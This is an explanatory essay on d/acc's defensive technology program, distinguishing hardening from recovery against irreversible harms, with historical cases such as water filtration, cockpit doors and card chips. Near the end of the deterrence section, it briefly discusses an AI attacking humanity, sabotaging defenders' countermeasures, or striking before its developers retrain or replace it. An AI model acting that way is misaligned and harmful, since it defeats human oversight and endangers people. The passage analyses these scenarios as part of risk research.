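# Hardening versus recovery in d/acc's defensive technology program

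## D/acc, resilience and the objection from irrecoverable failure

D/acc is a program for steering technological development, proposed in November 2023 by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Its supporters want to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they do not concentrate power in one government or company. Typical examples are clean indoor air, secure software and vaccines that hospitals anywhere could make themselves.

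Some researchers recommend preparing for dangerous uses of artificial intelligence by building resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. Critics object that no society recovers from extinction. D/acc suggests an answer to this objection, which is to put defenses in place beforehand that make the attack fail. Such defenses are a form of hardening, whereas recovery restores people, functions or institutions after the damage.

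### The 2023 essay

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) replied to a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier, praising technology and markets as the way to build it. Buterin agreed with much of the manifesto. He pointed to a century of rising life expectancy, in which even the world wars appear only as dips, and warned that delaying technology by a decade would do great harm. But he disagreed with Andreessen about how to choose what to build, because he did not believe that the pursuit of profit alone would lead to the right technologies. He argued that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and states to work on them.

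*My techno-optimism* describes two fears. One is that a superintelligent AI could turn on humanity and leave no survivors. The other is that the usual remedy, putting AI under the control of a central body, could lead to a tyranny that uses AI surveillance to prevent any opposition from ever dislodging it. In nine polls across several social media platforms, Buterin asked people whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single group, which was a corporation, a government or an international body depending on the poll. A majority chose delay every time. Such small polls prove little about public opinion, but they explain why he looked for a way to reduce the danger without putting a central body in charge of AI.

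The name "d/acc" plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wanted faster technological progress in all areas. Effective altruists had already spent years discussing differential technology development, the idea that society should bring protective technologies forward and hold dangerous ones back. Buterin himself described d/acc as a re-branding of this idea with more stress on liberal and democratic values. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) similarly called Buterin's essay a thoughtful account of what taking differential technology development seriously would mean.

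It also pleased people who agreed on little else. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, believed it might be the only text that both Andreessen and a popular account about fears of AI catastrophe had reposted with approval. By then Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, had opened a program for companies building defensive technology.

### Offense, defense and the four domains

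The central concept in d/acc is the offense-defense balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to succeed in a given domain relative to those a defender needs. Buterin's example of defense-dominant terrain is Switzerland. Invaders have to fight through mountains, so the Swiss need far fewer resources to hold their country than anyone would need to take it. The open Eurasian steppe favors attackers.

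In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that the Swiss can leave a great deal of power to their cantons partly because the Alps protect them and they do not need a strong central protector. Where defense is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. People cannot change geography, but they can choose which technologies to develop, and so can shift the balance between offense and defense in other domains. Technologies do not always sort cleanly into the two groups, since Buterin counts nuclear weapons as favoring offense but nuclear power as neutral, and he allows that one technology may play different roles at different times.

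Buterin first divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, then divides the world of atoms by scale. Macro physical defense includes missile shields, but in *My techno-optimism* he rates sturdy infrastructure as the most underrated item. He expects broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war, rather than blast and radiation, and he notes that satellite internet kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. Micro physical defense means biology, where he wanted filtered air, early detection of outbreaks and a pipeline that could produce vaccines locally within a month of the first sign of a pandemic. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, was already paying for work on several of these, including ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes.

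Buterin divides digital defense into two kinds, according to how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where the attacker is obvious, such as a stolen password. Its tools include secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems and cryptographic proofs that let people show they are entitled to something without revealing who they are. Information defense covers cases where the attacker is not obvious, such as a disputed news story. His favorite example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, which favors notes that users across the political spectrum approve. He admitted that calling this category defense takes some shoehorning, since several of its tools help well-meaning people reach agreement and do not fend anyone off.

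In January 2025 Buterin added another dimension, "survive vs thrive". He did not think a merely safe and decentralized world was enough to aim for, and he had noticed that the same tools often help people both survive and thrive. Solar panels and batteries, for example, support economic growth and also keep a town running when its usual supplies fail. If he is right, some defenses could spread for everyday reasons, among people who are not thinking about attacks.

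The same essay includes a short story set in 2042, in which a new virus appears that would have been five times worse than Covid twenty years earlier. Most people do nothing at first, because nearly every building already filters its air. Within about a day, pocket devices can recognize the virus. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay home if they test positive. This brings the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1, and two months later the outbreak has died out. The story is fiction and can't be used to estimate what air filters can do, but it shows that Buterin considers a defense successful if it prevents a pandemic, even though some people still catch the disease.

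He has kept to the theme since. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

### Resilience and AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distrust central control, but for different reasons. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that new methods may appear quickly but take decades to affect society, because firms and institutions have to reorganize before they can use them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge has already spread too widely, and that a society relying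 on keeping models out of the wrong hands is poorly protected once a model leaks. They recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk.

The journalist Derek Thompson was not persuaded about the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal at all and concluded that its dangers could justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They clarified that slow adoption protects jobs but not against misuse, since an attacker has no organization to reform before causing harm. Their case about misuse depends on the offense-defense balance and on what society does to improve it, and they concede that governments have so far done little.

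For a definition of resilience they turned to two law scholars at Arizona State University. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, described it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and placed it among four tools for governing new technologies. The tools differ in whether they operate before or after harm occurs, and in whether they let a technology go ahead or hold it back. Each comes with an example of where it should lead:

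| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (a crash involving an autonomous car) |

Marchant and Stevens illustrate resilience with a storm that hits a local electricity network. One dimension of resilience is how few households lose power, and the other is how fast the company reconnects those that do. Engineers can plan for both before a storm, for example by adding spare lines, but on their account these measures take effect only once something has gone wrong.

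### The objection

In early 2026 a research project on resilience in the age of AI asked a large group of people what individuals and societies should do. One of them was David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, replied that the questions took the continued existence of humans for granted, and that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He wants an international ban on the development of more powerful AI. His complaint can stand as a short argument:

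1. Some harms that AI could bring about are final, in that no later effort can restore what they destroy.
2. Resilience works by absorbing harm and then recovering from it.
3. Therefore resilience does not cover those harms.

The first premise is only that irrecoverable harms are possible. Extinction is the clearest case, and a permanent loss of human control over the future is another. Buterin accepts the premise. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 percent. But he does not consider every catastrophe final. In the 2023 essay, he expected a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to leave islands of civilization that could rebuild.

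Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developers or users with disastrous results, a speculative risk, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of striking the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurement settled the matter. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not refute the premise, and a government has to decide what to do before the research is finished.

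Marchant and Stevens nearly concede the whole objection. They say in a parenthesis that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible, which is why they assign the modified flu virus to precaution. They assign AI to resilience because the danger from superintelligence looked "diffuse and distant" to them in 2017, so the classification depends on a forecast. Krueger expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years. Anyone who shares that expectation should, by Marchant and Stevens's own rule, stop relying on resilience as they define it.

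D/acc offers a way to accept the first premise and deny the second. A society can deal with a harm by making attempts to cause it fail. If the air in most buildings carries too little virus to sustain an outbreak, an engineered airborne pathogen infects some people and then dies out. The society has no catastrophe to recover from, so it doesn't matter that recovery would have been impossible. Someone who prefers the narrower definition may say that this is no longer resilience. That would save the second premise, but the objection would lose most of its force because it would no longer apply to hardening.

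Buterin did not present d/acc as an answer to this argument. The contrast between hardening and recovery is a reconstruction, and his own word is defense. He writes of a world "hardened" against airborne pandemics and of "resilient" infrastructure without contrasting the two. His list of defensive technologies also includes settlements on other planets, which would not prevent a catastrophe on Earth. He did not claim in 2023 that the list dealt with superintelligent AI, which he called the elephant in the room. For that, he suggested that humans gradually merge with their machines.

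Buterin has come closest to the reconstructed argument in his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI takeover, where he wrote that defenses should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with the preference but doubted that people always have the choice. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible. Buterin had conceded as much in 2023, using the same example. He did not want a world in which everyone must wear armor, and he claimed the advantage for defensive technology only in domains where people can build it.

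The second premise does not fit Narayanan and Kapoor very well either, despite the definition they borrowed. They distinguish harms from shocks, such as the theft of a powerful model or a sudden jump in what attackers can do, and they want resilience to lower both the severity of harm and the likelihood that a shock leads to harm at all. The second aim amounts to hardening. In the 2026 essay they discuss response and recovery, but most of their examples are preventive. They want software makers to find and fix flaws before attackers use them, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In the first essay they had already named hardening critical infrastructure as a protection against both misuse and misaligned AI.

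Advocates of resilience and critics who worry about irrecoverable failure would fund many of the same defenses, but they disagree about how much those defenses have to achieve. For most cyberattacks, a measure that stops nine attempts in ten is a great success, because the victims of the tenth can restore their systems from backups. If the harm is irreversible, the same measure only delays it until an attempt succeeds.

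## What separates hardening from recovery

An attack's threat pathway is the series of steps it must complete to cause the intended harm. Someone who wants to start a pandemic must obtain a pathogen and release it among people, and the pathogen must then spread faster than health authorities can contain it. Hardening makes one of these steps fail, or makes it much less likely to succeed. Recovery begins at the end of the pathway, once there is damage to repair. Detection, response and containment come between hardening and recovery. The table gives examples for a pandemic and for ransomware, in which criminals break into a network, encrypt its files and demand money for the key.

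| | What it does | Pandemic | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Makes a step fail through measures already in place | Filtered air in most buildings | Software without the flaw that the criminals use |
| Detection and response | Finds an attack under way and interrupts it | Sequencing that reveals a new virus, followed by a public warning | Staff who notice the intruder and lock the account |
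| Containment | Keeps early damage from spreading | Quarantine around the first cases | Disconnecting infected machines |
| Recovery | Restores what the attack damaged | Treating patients and reopening schools | Restoring files from a backup |

Hardening can work even if nobody notices the attack, but response depends on people noticing in time. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes several ways response can fail. A pathogen with a long incubation period spreads widely before anyone recognizes the danger, and some events unfold too fast for any reaction. A disaster can also disable the response itself, so the paper advises against keeping the plan for a power outage on a computer.

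Both hardening and recovery need preparation, so the classification depends on what a measure does once the attack comes. A hospital that buys backup drives months before an attack has still prepared for recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats prevention and recovery as separate barriers, but notes that work on recovery starts before anything fails and that the same institutions may support both.

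### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm from AI into five stages: developers build a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Measures at the first two stages change which systems exist and who can use them. Measures at the later stages are adaptation, which comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defense makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy reduces the wider impact.

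In their main example, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, each tailored to trick its recipient into giving away access. Under avoidance, the company makes its staff's names and contact details hard to find. Under defense, it trains employees, installs tools that flag suspicious messages and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers, so that a foreign state that buys the stolen files gets misleading information.

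Hardening cuts across these categories. It includes much of defense and the part of avoidance that puts obstacles in the attacker's way. It excludes criminal penalties, which Bernardi and colleagues count as avoidance because the threat of punishment deters people. The false documents are harder to classify. They do not prevent the theft, but they are already on the server when it happens and may keep the buyer from copying the weapon. They are therefore hardening against the loss of life the weapon could cause, although the scheme lists them under remedy.

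Other remedies are clearly recovery. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account of the scheme for general readers, Bernardi suggests insurance or compensation for people who lose money to a phishing scam. These remedies return some of the victims' money after the scam has succeeded.

The disagreement over the false documents disappears once we specify which harm they are meant to prevent. Bernardi and colleagues recommend specifying a particular use, harm or impact before categorizing measures, because analysts can divide the same chain of events in several equally valid ways. The same advice applies to hardening, which is always against a particular harm.

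### A simple model of expected loss

For one pathway and one kind of harm, a simple model puts the pieces together:

Expected loss = attempts × chance of success × damage × share beyond recovery

Suppose a group of hospitals faces ten ransomware attacks a year. Each has a 20 percent chance of success, and a successful one does $5 million of damage. If the hospitals can recover nothing, they lose $10 million a year on average. Backups that let them recover 80 percent of their losses reduce that average to $2 million. Better security that lowers the chance of success from 20 to 4 percent also reduces it to $2 million, so the hospitals can choose whichever is cheaper.

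This is why a recovery-first strategy can make sense in ordinary cybersecurity. Nextgov's January 2026 commentary *Building government resilience in an era of AI-driven cyberattacks* argues that no set of defenses is perfect and that governments should judge their strength largely by how quickly they restore services. Its author is from Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery products, but the argument is reasonable for damage that a backup can repair.

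Extinction is total damage by definition, so the last factor is 1 no matter what anyone has prepared. Recovery lowers only that factor, so it cannot reduce the loss from extinction. That loss can be reduced only by lowering the number of attempts or the chance that one succeeds.

"Success" here must mean that the attack reaches the final harm. An engineered virus that kills millions but leaves a society able to rebuild has not caused extinction, and measures that keep it from going further lower the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate these stages by writing the probability of extinction as a product, p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that a danger causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Stored food and remote shelters reduce e. Helping survivors rebuild can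 therefore prevent extinction if it happens before the final step.

Halving any of the three factors halves the product, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise looking for the factor that can be halved the most times with the money available. A factor close to 100 percent is usually a poor choice. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food. With a large enough budget they would fund all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in each run out. Their rule favors hardening most strongly where e is close to 1 and nobody knows how to lower it. An AI that hunted down survivors would be such a case, since it could anticipate their plans.

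The expected-loss model has limits. Sienicki and Sienicki reject multiplying a single set of risk factors to estimate all dangers from AI, because misuse, accidents and loss of control work through different mechanisms. Each pathway needs its own estimates, and evidence for one step does not establish the next. The factors also influence each other, since attackers may give up when their chances of success fall or improve their methods after a failure.

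### Repeated attempts and closing a pathway

For a final harm, the relevant risk is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. If each of N independent attempts has a chance p of success, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a defense stops 99 percent of attempts, p is 0.01, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent.

| Share of attempts stopped | At least one success in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
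|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the total risk from 20 attempts below 1 percent, a defense would have to stop about 99.95 percent of attempts. Few defenders could measure a rate that high, because they would need thousands of realistic tests to see a handful of failures.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can lower or raise the total risk. If a lock has a 99 percent chance of being sound and stopping everyone, and a 1 percent chance of having a hidden flaw that lets everyone in, twenty attempts carry a total risk of only 1 percent. But attackers also learn from failures and share what they learn, so the twentieth attempt may be more dangerous than the first.

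Almost any reduction in risk is worthwhile, but a pathway is closed only when the attack no longer works in practice, even if someone tries it repeatedly. Adding partial barriers may slowly achieve this, but some defenses have a threshold beyond which they stop the attack instead of only lowering the risk.

Infectious disease has such a threshold at a reproduction number (R) of 1. If R is 2, a single case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Cutting R to 1.6 reduces this to about 110, but the outbreak still grows. At 0.8, the outbreak dies out after an average of five cases, including the first. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin guesses that cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immune defenses could together reduce transmission 10- to 20-fold, enough to stop every existing airborne disease.

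In software, a machine-checked proof can create a different kind of threshold. It can show, for example, that a program never writes outside its own memory, which rules out a whole class of bugs. An attacker who needs such a bug then gains nothing by making more attempts.

Both thresholds depend on assumptions. An R below 1 does not protect the people an attacker infects directly, and an attacker could release a pathogen in many places. The proof covers only the properties written into the specification and assumes that the hardware behaves as expected. Closing one pathway may still leave others open, so Sienicki and Sienicki warn against drawing conclusions about overall risk from one blocked step.

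### Cases that are hard to classify

Vaccination during an outbreak is hardening for people who have not yet been exposed to the virus, because it makes them less likely to be infected, but it cannot cure people already in hospital. For the country as a whole, the campaign is a response to an attack under way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock, and puts vaccine stockpiles under recovery. It notes that the categories overlap and that there is little evidence on how well most of the measures work against AI risks.

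A patch issued after the first intrusion protects every organization that installs it before the attackers arrive, but it does not restore what the first victim lost. Patching is therefore response for the software industry as a whole and hardening for most individual users. The frameworks also classify it differently. Bengio and colleagues list patching under resistance, while Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, count the rate at which a country adopts patches as part of its capacity to cope with a shock. More importantly for final harms, defenders can learn from a first victim only if the first attack leaves someone else unharmed.

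A firebreak is a strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading. It does not prevent ignition, and the trees on the fire's side still burn, so for their owner it is containment. For a town on the other side it is hardening, because it is in place before the fire starts and blocks the fire's path to the town. A line that firefighters dig in front of the flames would be response. Dividing a computer network into segments works much like a firebreak, and Bengio and colleagues list it under absorption.

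Offline backups provide both recovery from a ransomware attack and hardening against it. They are recovery because they restore lost files. They are also hardening because a hospital that can restore its files has less reason to pay the ransom. Payment is the last step of the attack, so a backup may defeat the extortion even after the encryption has succeeded. Backups don't help against a threat to publish patient records that the criminals have copied.

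The same backup can also help deter attacks. If most victims can restore their data and refuse to pay, ransomware earns less and fewer criminals will bother with it. Each victim's recovery then helps harden the society, because it reduces attacks even on organizations without backups. Funders who reject every recovery measure on principle would miss such cases. A final harm has no equivalent, because nobody would be left to restore anything or make the next attack less attractive.

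### Deterrence by denial

Attackers who expect to fail may not try. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2018) distinguishes two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with retaliation, such as sanctions or a nuclear strike. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to achieve its aim, for example by stationing enough troops on a border to defeat an invasion. In the expected-loss model, hardening can thus reduce both the chance that an attack succeeds and, as a result, the number of attempts.

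According to Mazarr, most classic studies treat denial as more reliable than punishment. Troops in the path of an invasion are hard to misread, while an aggressor may doubt that the defender will carry out a threat once doing so becomes dangerous. Denial also has an advantage when nobody can tell who attacked, since defending does not require knowing whom to punish.

Denial is broader than hardening, though. Borghard and Lonergan (2023), in *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace*, recommend denial but consider better defenses alone too narrow. They want it to center on operations against the attackers' own cyber activities, which in Buterin's terms is closer to hunting wolves than to armoring sheep.

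Whether hardening deters attackers depends partly on what each attempt costs them. A criminal who stands to gain $1 million and pays $20,000 per attempt needs a chance of success above 2 percent to expect a profit, so a defense that stops 99 percent of attempts makes the attack unprofitable. If AI reduces the cost of an attempt to $500, the attack becomes very profitable against the same defense. Cheap, automated attacks are therefore much harder to deter by denial than invasions are. Even a criminal who gives up on one target may move to a weaker one.

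Denial also deters attackers only through what they believe. A hidden defense may stop an attack, but it cannot discourage anyone who does not know about it. Mazarr adds that aggressors act from desperation as often as from opportunity. A government that expects to lose power if it waits may accept poor odds, and so may a terrorist group that values the attempt itself. Deterrence cannot prevent accidents, but a filter removes a virus that escaped from a laboratory as well as one released on purpose.

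Buterin applies deterrence by denial to AI itself. He concedes that an all-out biological attack by a powerful AI would be extremely dangerous even with good defenses. But he expects that a high chance of partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a strong position, because it would have much to lose. The argument is weaker for an AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it soon, since it would lose more by waiting. Kokotajlo also objected that a more capable AI might find a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. It would then rate its chances of success higher than the defenders do, and the defenses would not deter it.

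## Past cases in which hardening closed a threat pathway

Cities, companies and governments have closed or nearly closed threat pathways before. Four of the five cases below took decades to go from the first working barrier to wide coverage.

| Threat pathway | Barrier | From first use to wide coverage | Who required it and who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| City water carries typhoid and cholera into homes | Sand filters and chlorine | First filtered public supply in 1804; most large US cities had both by 1940 | City councils decided, and residents paid |
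| Callers play control tones into the telephone | Control signals on a separate channel | First trial in 1922; nearly complete by the late 1980s | The Bell System decided and paid |
| Criminals copy a card's magnetic stripe | A chip that creates a new code for each payment | French bank cards in the 1980s; 80 percent of US shops by 2019 | Card networks set the rules, banks bought the cards and shops bought the readers |
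| Hijackers force their way into the cockpit | Reinforced, locked doors | 2001 to 2003 on US airliners | Governments required the doors, and airlines paid with some public help |
| Smallpox spreads from person to person | Vaccination, combined with tracing of cases | 1796 to 1977 | The World Health Organization coordinated, and affected countries paid most of the cost |

### Clean water

In the 19th century many cities took their drinking water from the same rivers and lakes that received their sewage. Bacteria from one infected person could reach thousands of others through the pipes. A slow sand filter interrupts this pathway. As water sinks through the sand, a sticky film forms on the surface and traps most of the bacteria. Chlorine kills many of those that remain.

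The cholera epidemic of 1892 in northern Germany came close to a controlled experiment in water filtration. The bacteriologist Robert Koch described it in *Wasserfiltration und Cholera* ("Water Filtration and Cholera", 1893). Hamburg, Altona and Wandsbek practically formed one city, but each had its own water supply. Hamburg took unfiltered water from the Elbe above the city. Altona took its water from below Hamburg, where the river was dirtier, but filtered it. Wandsbek filtered water from a lake. Cholera devastated Hamburg and largely spared the other two. *History of Sanitation* quotes Koch on a street along the border where the Hamburg side had cholera and the Altona side had none, although the only difference he could find between them was the water.

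The filters protected people only while all the water passed through them. *The Book World of Medicine and Science*, a column from December 1893, reports that cholera returned to Altona after one filter froze. In East London in 1866, according to a medical talk printed as *Cholera*, a pump broke down and the water company sent unfiltered water into the district. Cholera broke out two days later. The company's engineer told investigators that nothing had changed, and they found the record of the repair in the company's books only on the third day.

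American cities were slow to adopt filters. *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (Cutler and Miller, 2004) describes reformers who spent years or decades persuading city councils to act. Even councils that agreed on the need for clean water argued over whether the city or a contractor should provide it and which kind of filter to build. Chlorine spread faster because it was cheap. Jersey City began using it continuously in 1908. *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019) covers 25 large cities, all of which did the same within twenty years.

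Typhoid killed 39 of every 100,000 residents of these 25 cities in 1900 and fewer than one in 1940. Anderson and colleagues compared cities before and after they began filtering their water, adjusting for changes common to all cities and for each city's own trend. They found that filtration cut typhoid deaths by about 36 percent on average. They estimate that most of the decline would have happened without any filter plants, leaving the 1940 rate at about 8 per 100,000. They found no clear effect of chlorine on typhoid.

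Phillips, Owers and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in historical typhoid transmission across 16 U.S. cities, 1889-1931*, studied spending instead of particular technologies. Each additional dollar per resident (about $16 in 2017 dollars) invested in the water supply was associated with a 5 percent fall in typhoid transmission, and each additional dollar per resident invested in sewers with a 6 percent fall. These are correlations, and cities that spent more on pipes may have improved in other ways too. But the results fit the view that several overlapping measures closed the pathway together.

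Clean water's effect on deaths from all causes is much more disputed. Cutler and Miller originally credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in mortality in 13 large cities between 1900 and 1936, and with three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality. Anderson and colleagues rechecked the data and found errors in 79 of the 410 infant death counts. Cutler and Miller accepted the corrections in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"* (2020). Their estimate of how much filtration reduced infant mortality fell from about 35 percent to 12 percent, but their estimate of clean water's share of the decline in total mortality fell only from 43 to 38 percent.

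Anderson and colleagues put the effect of filtration on total mortality at 1 to 2 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. Part of the gap between estimates comes from judgment calls. Researchers have to estimate each city's population between censuses, and changing the method reduces the effect by more than a third. They also have to choose a start year for filtration in Philadelphia, which opened its filter plants in stages from 1902 to 1909. In a rejoinder, Anderson, Charles and Rees called the effect on total mortality extremely fragile.

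Both teams find almost the same effect on typhoid, however, and typhoid is the better test of the barrier because filters work against waterborne disease. A city could nearly eliminate waterborne disease while most of its residents still died of other causes.

The typhoid that remained after water filtration reached people by other routes. Washington spent $3 million on a filter plant that opened in 1905, but typhoid deaths did not fall as expected. *Typhoid Fever and Filtration*, a 1907 medical journal editorial on the case, pointed out that milk and oysters also carried the disease. *Typhoid Control in an Era of Antimicrobial Resistance* describes how some people who had recovered kept shedding the bacteria for years without symptoms. Health officials had to find these carriers and keep them from preparing food.

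### Telephone control signals

Until the 1970s, American long-distance telephone equipment sent its control signals over the same line that carried the conversation. A 2,600-hertz tone meant the line was idle. From around 1960, hobbyists and criminals built "blue boxes" that produced this tone. Flory (1990), in *The great blue box phone frauds*, explains how they worked. The caller dialed a free number and played the tone into the receiver. The equipment at the far end treated the call as finished and waited for a new one, but the caller's local exchange kept the connection open. The caller then played the tones for any number in the world, and the billing records showed a free or very cheap call.

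Telephone companies first relied on detection. They searched billing records for suspiciously long calls to free numbers, recorded suspects' lines and took some of them to court. The permanent fix was to move the control signals to a separate data link between exchanges. Callers had no access to that link, so the tones they played could not affect it. This closed the pathway in the strict sense. The evidence for this is mainly the design itself, rather than a comparison of losses before and after.

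The idea of separate signaling was much older than the fraud. The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, tried a mechanical version between New York and Philadelphia in 1922. According to Flory, engineers rejected separate signaling in the 1950s as too expensive and difficult. It became practical when computers began to control the exchanges. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, report that the first link opened in May 1976 and that the company planned to cover about 80 percent of its long-distance trunk lines by 1985. They list fraud as only one weakness of the old system, which also took 10 to 20 seconds to connect some calls and needed expensive equipment at both ends of every line. Bell might have taken much longer to make the change if its only benefit had been stopping blue boxes.

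Telephone fraud continued by other means, with thieves stealing the numbers that let customers charge calls to an account. Bichler and Clarke's *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal* studies a Manhattan bus station where "hustlers" sold cheap international calls on stolen numbers. Some got the numbers by looking over travelers' shoulders as they dialed, and others bought them from hackers. The hustlers also placed calls through private companies' switchboards after office hours.

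At the end of 1990 the station's management blocked direct international dialing. The hustlers left but soon came back, because they could still reach international lines through individual telephone companies' access codes, which federal competition rules did not allow the station to block. Managers then fenced off 110 phones outside rush hours, and in 1992 tested software that stopped callers from dialing onward through company switchboards. The hustlers quickly abandoned the test phones. Managers needed several attempts to find a barrier that worked, because the hustlers could look for ways around each one.

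### Chips in payment cards

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a different code for each payment, which makes a copied code useless for the next one. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) says that the company started moving the United States to chips in 2011, and that counterfeiting was the main type of card fraud there around 2015, when Visa was encouraging shops and banks to adopt chips.

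The card networks announced that from October 2015 a shop without a chip reader would have to cover the loss if someone paid with a counterfeit of a chip card. No law required shops to buy the readers. The number of US locations that accepted chips grew from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, according to Visa (2019). Counterfeit fraud fell 87 percent between September 2015 and March 2019 at shops that had upgraded. It fell 62 percent across all shops, because criminals could still use copied stripes at those without chip readers. These figures come from Visa, which had an interest in showing success, but one would expect a large fall from the technology.

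A card's chip does not protect payments made by typing the card number into a website. The Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, reported in a February 2026 briefing that fraud rates for debit payments without the physical card rose between 2015 and 2021. Online shopping also grew over those years, but that alone would raise the total amount stolen, not the rate per dollar spent. Some criminals probably moved from shops to websites, although the figures do not track individual criminals.

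In-person fraud also persisted, because thieves can use a stolen card with its original chip. Orrick (2026), a law firm that summarized the briefing, notes that fraud with lost or stolen cards continued to rise through 2023. Counterfeiting also increased again on some smaller debit networks. Although the chip nearly closed the counterfeiting pathway at the shops that adopted it, overall losses on debit cards from larger banks more than doubled between 2011 and 2023, from 7.8 to 17.6 cents per $100 spent, according to Federal Reserve figures in ICBA's *Fed report* (2025).

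### Cockpit doors

The hijackers of September 11, 2001 needed to reach the controls, and the cockpit doors of the time were too flimsy to stop them. Congress passed an aviation security law that November, and regulators gave airlines until April 2003 to fit doors that could withstand forced entry and gunfire. The technology already existed, and the Israeli airline El Al had protected its cockpits for years. This was by far the fastest of the five cases, but it followed an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people.

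No hijacker has since forced a way into the cockpit of a US airliner and taken control. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the doors. Passengers used to sit quietly during hijackings because they expected to be released, but after 2001 they had good reason to fight. Governments also tightened airport screening and put more armed officers on flights. Terrorists continued to target airliners in other ways. In 2006 British police stopped a plot to destroy several transatlantic flights with liquid explosives, an attack that stronger doors would not have prevented.

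The doors also created a new danger. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Crew members could open the door with an emergency code, but someone in the cockpit could override it, so that a hijacker couldn't get in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the code. The captain tried to break down the door but failed, because it had been built on the assumption that any attacker would be outside the cockpit.

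European regulators responded by recommending that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times, but relaxed the advice the following year. A door that nobody can open from outside gives the most protection against hijackers but is also the most dangerous if a pilot is murderous, so designers have to weigh the two risks.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is the most complete success, though hardening alone did not achieve it. The English doctor Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with the milder cowpox protected people against smallpox. Vaccination eliminated the disease from Europe and North America by the middle of the 20th century. In 1967, when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox, there were still over 10 million cases a year, mostly in Asia and Africa.

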